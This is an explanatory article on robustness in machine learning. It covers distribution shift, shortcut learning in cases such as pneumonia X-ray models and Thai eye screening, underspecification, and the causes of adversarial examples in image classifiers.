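# Robustness training for machine-learning models: how models are trained to handle unfamiliar, noisy and hostile inputs

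## What does it mean to train a model for robustness?

Robustness training is a set of methods for building machine-learning models that keep working when conditions differ from those in training. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It can do very well on data that resemble its examples but fail when dirt gets on a camera lens, a hospital buys a new scanner, or somebody alters an image to cause a mistake. Engineers try to prevent these failures by changing the examples, the quantity that training minimises, or the training procedure itself. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. One example is a classifier that reads road signs for a car.

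### Ordinary training and testing

Training starts from a large collection of photographs of signs, each labelled with the correct answer, such as "stop", "give way" or "speed limit 50". Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The model, usually a neural network, is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. It takes the colour values of a photograph and produces a probability for each kind of sign. A loss function then expresses the error as a single number. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a real stop sign, a probability of 0.9 on "stop" gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

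Next the training program computes the gradient, which shows for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes another small batch of photographs, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This is stochastic gradient descent, the main way of training neural networks. It is based on the principle of empirical risk minimisation. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that the average loss on the available examples serves as an estimate of the average loss over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute.

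A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs, so a low loss on them proves little about how it will handle new ones. Engineers therefore set some labelled photographs aside before training and count how many of these the finished model gets right. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the American defence research agency DARPA made such held-out testing a norm in the late 1980s, after finding it hard to tell whether researchers who had promised rapid progress on vision and translation had made any.

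Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the error measured on held-out data is a fair estimate of the error on new cases. The test photographs must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from the same source, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 photographs and an accuracy of 95%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 percentage points; with 10,000, it moves the score by about 0.2. Independence is easy to lose without noticing. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives data ordered in time as a case where it fails. Dashboard video is one example, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test partly measures how well the model remembers its training data.

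Even when all three conditions hold, the held-out score is a reliable guide only to performance on new photographs from the same source, with the same mix of cities, cameras and seasons. That source, including how often each kind of photograph appears, is the training distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model meets in use, and the held-out score gives no guarantee of how the model will perform under one.

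Even a small shift in the data can lower a model's accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original methods as closely as they could. Even so, accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not cope with the difference. Years of tuning models to the old test images seemed not to be the cause, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but they overstated how often a model would be right on new images.

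### What "robust" has to specify

No one can check the claim that the road-sign classifier is "robust" until the word is defined more precisely. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a definition in 2023 that several later authors have adopted. They call a target robust to a modifier if changes to the modifier, within a stated domain, alter the target by no more than a stated tolerance. For the road signs, the target might be accuracy, the modifier the weather in the photographs, the domain everything from drizzle to heavy rain, and the tolerance two percentage points. Once all four are specified, a tester can collect wet photographs and check the claim. A developer could pass by testing only in drizzle if the domain were left out, and no drop in accuracy would count as failure if there were no stated tolerance.

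Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the same idea to two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what, and apply them to the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metrics or thresholds, and Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the technical standards now in preparation will be specific enough to fill the gap. One reason for this lack of detail is that the right tolerance depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that a tool supporting clinical decisions can tolerate a much smaller loss of performance than a spam filter can.

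Stability is also useful only if the model is accurate on unaltered inputs. A classifier that answers "stop" to every photograph is perfectly stable under rain, snow and deliberate tampering. A common score has a milder form of this problem. It divides a model's accuracy on altered inputs by its accuracy on unaltered ones, so a model that falls from 95% to 90% scores 0.95, and one that falls from 60% to 58% scores 0.97, though the first is right far more often in both conditions. Anyone comparing models needs both accuracies as well as the ratio.

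### Ordinary risk and robust risk

For changes made by an attacker, the definition has a standard mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. Ordinary training aims at a low average loss, the ordinary risk:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

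Here θ stands for the weights, x for a photograph, y for its correct label, L for the loss and 𝒟 for the training distribution; the symbol 𝔼 means "average over". The robust risk has one extra step inside the average:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a perturbation, a change to the photograph, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For each photograph, the attacker picks the permitted change that produces the highest loss, and the robust risk is the average of these losses. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three photographs, so its ordinary risk on them is 0.2. If the worst permitted changes push the losses to 0.4, 2.5 and 3.1, its robust risk is 2.0, ten times as high. Robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, because the attacker can always make no change.

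Mądry and colleagues value this quantity because it amounts to a guarantee. If the worst loss is small, every permitted attack fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee applies only within 𝒮, and it still averages over the training distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the second limit explicit by saying that robust learning requires stable predictions only around typical data. A classifier with very low robust risk on photographs from Lisbon therefore has no guarantee on photographs from a mountain town in January.

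The size of 𝒮 is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A common value in image research is 8/255. A computer stores each pixel as three colour values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because programs usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the limit about 0.03. The limit applies to each value separately, and all of them can change at once; mathematicians call this way of measuring distance the L-infinity norm. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the number of permitted versions of it has thousands of digits. Nobody can try them all, so adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the model on the worst versions that a search can find.

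The budget of 8 steps on every value is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues themselves wanted fuller notions of visual similarity. A black sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, but any driver would still read the sign. The budget doesn't suit weather either, because, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out, natural scenes vary in ways that no small limit per pixel can capture. Accidental damage also isn't chosen to cause the most errors, so researchers often replace the maximum with an average over a list of realistic changes. This standard is easier to meet, and it measures average rather than worst-case performance.

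### What has changed since training?

Since the change has to be named, it helps to sort changes by where they come from. They can be divided roughly into four kinds, and the road-sign classifier can encounter all of them.

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that somebody has deliberately tampered with. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of such attacks, uses a carefully modified stop sign as its example.

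Data robustness is a model's stability against faulty or noisy data. Data can be poor without anyone intending harm, as when a camera sensor adds grain in the dark, heavy compression smears an image, or a tired worker mislabels some of the training photographs.

Environmental robustness is a model's ability to handle changes in its surroundings, even when the camera works perfectly and nobody is trying to fool the model. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a model trained on traffic signs from a region where it rarely snows, which then meets the same signs in a snowstorm. A new country with differently drawn signs would pose the same kind of problem.

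The model can also change while the photographs stay like those in training. An engineer may round the network's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a cheap chip in the car. A memory fault may flip a single bit in one weight. Fine-tuning, a later round of training on new signs, shifts many weights at once and may damage the model's earlier abilities. In its narrow sense, "model robustness" means stability against such changes to the weights.

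The division is useful, but its categories overlap. Snow on the lens is both bad data and a change in surroundings. A wrong label in the training set doesn't quite fit the question "what has changed since training?", because the error was there before training began. Poisoning is even harder to place, because an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, so the motive belongs with attacks and the damage with faulty data. It is better classified by its remedy than by its motive. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that adversarial training may harden a classifier against small changes to its inputs without detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training data, while statistical methods that throw out suspicious examples give no assurance about altered inputs. Some theorists would remove the boundaries altogether. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats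 each tiny adversarial change as an artificial "environment", so that adversarial training and training across real environments both become ways of evening out performance across contexts. The two methods are mathematically related, but a car maker still has to decide whether to collect photographs of snow or to simulate an attacker.

Other authors divide the field differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a specification from the German standards institute DIN numbered DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that the first concerns mathematically optimised attacks and the second concerns natural noise and outliers. DIN also counts dataset shift as corruption, so a grainy sensor and an unfamiliar country fall into the same category, and the specification has no category for altered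 weights. *Trustworthy AI*, by Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), uses three levels (data, algorithms and systems) and puts poisoning under algorithms. A chapter in O'Reilly's *Robustness* classifies problems only by whether they occur at training time or test time.

At the other extreme, technical report TR 24028 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", including external interference and harsh conditions. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report's description is broad enough to cover damaged hardware and altered weights, which DIN's two headings leave out, but taken literally, it sets a standard that no system could meet. For classifiers, the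 report describes a narrower standard of consistent answers on known inputs and on inputs "within a certain range", which is close to Freiesleben and Grote's account. The standards also disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found that TR 24028 makes reliability part of robustness, while a later ISO/IEC quality model makes robustness part of reliability.

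In most of the literature, "model robustness" means a model's robustness in general, usually to changed inputs, but it can also mean robustness to errors in the model's weights. Ben Braiek and Khomh define it as stable performance when the input data vary, and *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) uses it for stable outputs under small random changes to the inputs. Sometimes both meanings appear on one page. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) begin with a definition about errors in a model's parameters, which are its weights, and then describe the field's two main branches, adversarial and natural robustness, in terms of changed inputs.

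## Why do models that fit their training data fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the object in the picture. If stop signs in the training photographs mostly stand at a certain kind of street corner, a model can lower its loss by learning to recognize the corner. A model that does this will also score well on held-out photographs from the same source, because the same kind of corner appears in them.

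### How a shortcut wins

Suppose a training set holds equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, with 95% of the cows standing on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right 95% of the time. A rule based on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, whatever the background, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If each rule gives its predictions a probability equal to its accuracy, the average cross-entropy is about 0.20 for the background rule and 0.33 for the shape rule, so training favors the background rule. If the backgrounds are then swapped, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background rule's accuracy drops to 5%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

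A real network can use both clues at once. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the best combination has a loss of about 0.12, lower than either rule alone, so training favors it. But when the clues conflict, the combined model follows the background, which is the stronger evidence in the training data. It calls a cow on a beach a camel even though it has learned what a cow looks like. It therefore also scores 95% in training and 5% after the swap.

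An image's background can be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many separate failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their cases include classifiers that missed cows on beaches and one that labelled a green hillside with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep". Many standard image networks also rely more on texture than on outline, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

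Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out images with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut. The shortcuts a model can learn therefore depend on its design as well as its training data.

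### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Hospital data contain unintended shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but on only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

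The researchers scored the networks by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at NIH and Mount Sinai and 77% of those in Indiana.

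The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because most pairs there match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free patient from the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank such a pair correctly without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

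A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source as the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

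The network could therefore have used the hospital as a clue. To test whether networks did this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
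|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals, but the gain never carried over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one. Networks trained on a single hospital system did about as well in Indiana as at home, within the margin of error, though each did worse on the other large system.

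A model trained and used in a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. Testing at another hospital would not reveal some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learns to spot the tube may score well at every hospital but still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

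### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, a screening system developed by Google could not grade some of the photographs it was given. The system checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Over eight months, Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics that were using the system, where they observed and interviewed nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

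MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team then had eye specialists review the ungradable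 images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

The diagnoses themselves seem to have held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that compared a deep-learning system with retina specialists on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For disease that threatened sight, the system's accuracy was 94.7% and the specialists' 93.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The system caught 91.4% of the cases and the specialists 84.8%. Rejecting a dark photograph is safer than guessing, but each rejection meant that someone had to make a journey or lose a day's work, and laboratory accuracy figures didn't show how many photographs would be rejected.

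### Equal scores, different models

In the cow and camel example, the shortcut won because it scored higher. If every cow stood on grass, every camel stood on sand, and shape were a perfect guide, both rules would score 100%, and the photographs would give no reason to prefer one over the other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The same data and training procedure can produce many models that have equally good held-out scores but may behave very differently on other inputs.

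"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives an epidemic as its simplest illustration. In a standard model of infection, early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. With invented values, a β of 0.3 and a D of 5 days give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so do a β of 0.15 and a D of 20 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. The pair a program finds when it fits the early curve depends on where its search began.

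Something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, can affect how well a neural network handles unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The copies varied much less on some other unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

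The same thing happened with a model for diabetic retinopathy. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The predicted probabilities of two copies were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that sampling error was unlikely to explain the larger spread.

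The difference between the two problems matters in practice. When 95% of the cows stand on grass, a model that ignores the background loses some accuracy on the training distribution. Under underspecification, a model with the better rule loses no accuracy, but the ordinary test can't identify that model. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which are extra tests of a particular behaviour the application needs, such as steady accuracy across cameras.

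### Three kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut does harm only when the inputs change, and they can change in several ways. Statisticians describe the source of the examples by a joint probability of inputs x and labels y, which they can split up in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the correct answer for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. A new camera in an eye clinic is an example, if a doctor would still give each photograph the same diagnosis. Engineers can often detect this shift without new labels by comparing the new inputs with the old ones, for example by training a second classifier to tell them apart. If it does much better than guessing, the inputs have changed. The network that recognised hospitals from their X-rays was in effect such a detector. This method cannot show whether the change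 does any harm, and it may flag a harmless change of image format.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, P(y), change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a pneumonia detector catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, as in the Mount Sinai data, 82% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% have it, that figure drops to 8%. An engineer can also see signs of this shift without new labels, because the share of patients flagged falls from 37.2% to 10.8%. If the detector's error rates are still known, the engineer can calculate the new disease rate: (10.8 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 1%. But the calculation depends on pneumonia looking the same in both places. A new scanner that made the detector less sensitive could also reduce the number of alarms.

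In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. In the X-ray study, for example, Mount Sinai labelled an X-ray as pneumonia whenever a radiologist named it as a possibility. This standard was looser than elsewhere, so two identical X-rays could have different labels. When only this relation changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same, and no test on unlabelled data can detect the shift. Someone has to label new cases and compare those labels with the model's answers.

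Real changes seldom come one at a time. In the X-ray study, the scanners, disease rates and labelling standards all differed. The type of shift can also depend on which features a model uses. For anyone who looks at the whole photograph, putting a cow on sand changes the input but not the correct label. For a model that uses only the background, the same swap is a concept shift, because sand used to indicate "camel" and now usually indicates "cow".

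### Rare cases and the limits of more data

Models can also do badly on rare cases, even when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose one road sign in a thousand warns of a tram crossing. A classifier that gets every tram sign wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and a test set of 1,000 photographs will contain about one such sign, so the failure is easy to miss. The classifier also has few examples to learn from, since 10,000 training photographs will contain about ten tram signs, perhaps all in daylight.

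Large networks often deal with rare examples by memorising them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of Vitaly Feldman, who devised a precise measure of memorisation. It compares how often a photograph is labelled correctly by many networks trained with it and by many trained without it. If 90% are right with it and 20% without it, its memorisation score is 0.7. Feldman argued that some memorisation is unavoidable when data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each appear only once or twice. A network trained on a single example of a kind has no broader pattern to learn, so memorising that example is the best preparation for the next one like it.

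Memorising a photograph helps a model only with very similar photographs, and models memorise mislabelled examples just as well. A strange but correctly labelled sign and an ordinary sign with the wrong label both have a high loss early in training, and Li and colleagues warn that researchers often treat the two alike. Methods that stop a model from memorising errors may therefore also discard the unusual examples it needs to serve small groups fairly.

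More data from the same source helps with rare cases, since ten times as many photographs will include about ten times as many tram signs, but it does much less to correct a shortcut. If the cow and camel collection grows from 10,000 photographs to a million, the number of animals on the "wrong" ground rises from 500 to 50,000. But the other 950,000 photographs, still 95% of the collection, support the background rule, and the rule's average loss is still 0.20. The extra photographs only make the estimate of that 95% more precise. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about very large real datasets, which still contain many shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts come from nature, since cows do graze on grass.

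A different mixture of photographs would help. If the background matched the animal in fewer than 90% of them, the shape rule would have a lower loss than the background rule. At 50%, the background would carry no information about the animal. A developer can collect more photographs of cows on sand or use a training method that gives rare combinations extra weight.

Pretraining, a first round of training on a huge general collection, gives a model many more patterns to draw on, but in experiments by D'Amour and colleagues it did not determine which ones the model used. They fine-tuned 30 copies of an image classifier pretrained on about 300 million pictures. The copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on heavily pixelated images and 46.2% on images with altered contrast, compared with 19.7% and 9.1% for the ResNet-50 copies. But the pretrained copies' accuracies on the contrast test had a standard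 deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

They also examined BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, so the numbers don't transfer to today's systems. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models therefore relied on the gender stereotype far less than others, and their scores on the sentence task gave little indication of which ones.

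## Why can a tiny deliberate change fool an accurate model?

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they had made an accurate image classifier label photographs "ostrich" after slightly altering them, though it had classified the originals correctly. They picked a wrong answer and ran a program that searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. On AlexNet, a leading network of the time, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value. People could hardly see them. The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

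Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network still read 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them barely readable. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others. The researchers split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes designed for the first network made the second misread 5.9% of the digits, and 43% when enlarged to a strength of 0.1. Random noise of that strength made it misread only 2.7%.

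Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. That would explain why ordinary test images never turn out to be adversarial, but not why two networks trained on different images of digits are fooled by so many of the same adversarial examples.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which a linear score illustrates. Such a score multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. Take a thumbnail with 3,072 colour values and weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so that all the small effects point the same way:

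$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3072\approx 0.96$$

If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel out, so the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values and comes to about 0.017. Suppose the program answers "stop" whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5. A typical random change would not affect the answer, but the deliberate change would reverse it. The gap between the two shifts widens with the size of the image. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values and the same weights, the deliberate shift is about 47 and the typical random shift is about 0.12.

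Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for a linear model to work on networks too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

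$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits despite the large budget, because each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

The linear account also explains why attacks carry over between networks. An attack's success depends on the direction of the change, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one often fools another. When the network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

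Later tests contradicted the assumption that a network is linear around each image. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear formula in each region of possible images. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that attacks work better in several small steps than in one, which would not happen if one formula held throughout. These findings weaken the explanation but don't refute its main idea, because small effects can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear.

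### Fragile patterns that predict the answer

The linear account does not explain why a network's weights respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of these patterns do predict the correct label. Suppose certain pixels were always three steps brighter than average in photographs of cats and three steps darker in photographs of dogs. Nobody would notice, but a network could use the pattern to separate the two animals perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight steps could then shift a cat's pixels from +3 to −5, which is on the dog side of the average.

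They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The brightness pattern meets the first condition but fails the second. Ordinary training still rewards it, just as it rewards a shortcut.

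To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, the researchers altered the training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each image, they chose a target class at random, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

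In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so that every cat might become a "deer". A network that relied on the visible shapes would then call normal cats "deer" and score close to zero.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
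| Altered, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, traces of visible features may have raised accuracy slightly, but in the fixed version they could only have lowered it. The small adversarial changes must therefore have contained information that also holds in normal photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

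Not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues also built attacks that fooled one network but not other copies trained from different random seeds. Networks trained on those images scored only 11.3% and 7.8% on normal photographs, so the changes contained almost nothing of general use. The researchers call them bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. They then tested each successful attack on four other copies. At a budget of 1/255, the copies hardly reacted to 64% of the attacks, which suggests that most were bugs. At the usual budget of 8/255, the share was 0.2%, so fragile features seem to account for nearly all of those attacks, at least for this network and attack method.

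A reverse experiment gave weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images containing mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced some robustness. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that fragile features had come back during ordinary training.

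One possible reason is that fragile features are hard to separate from visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features should count as useful, since a useful feature should also help with tasks other than the classification it came from.

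### Features that share space

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few are active at once, but their directions must overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs. But an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until together they activate the one the attacker wants, much as changes to many pixels add up in the linear sum.

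Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small models of those sizes, where they could control the overlap. More overlap made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise found that overlap is enough to make models vulnerable in artificial settings. The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker, because Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition there only indirectly and could not change it to test the effect on robustness.

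### Classes that take in almost everything

Salvatore and colleagues asked how much images can vary while a network still confidently labels them "cat". They defined a class's region as all possible inputs, including meaningless noise, to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To find examples, they started with an image of random colour values and changed it step by step along the gradient that raised the probability of "cat", until that probability passed 0.9.

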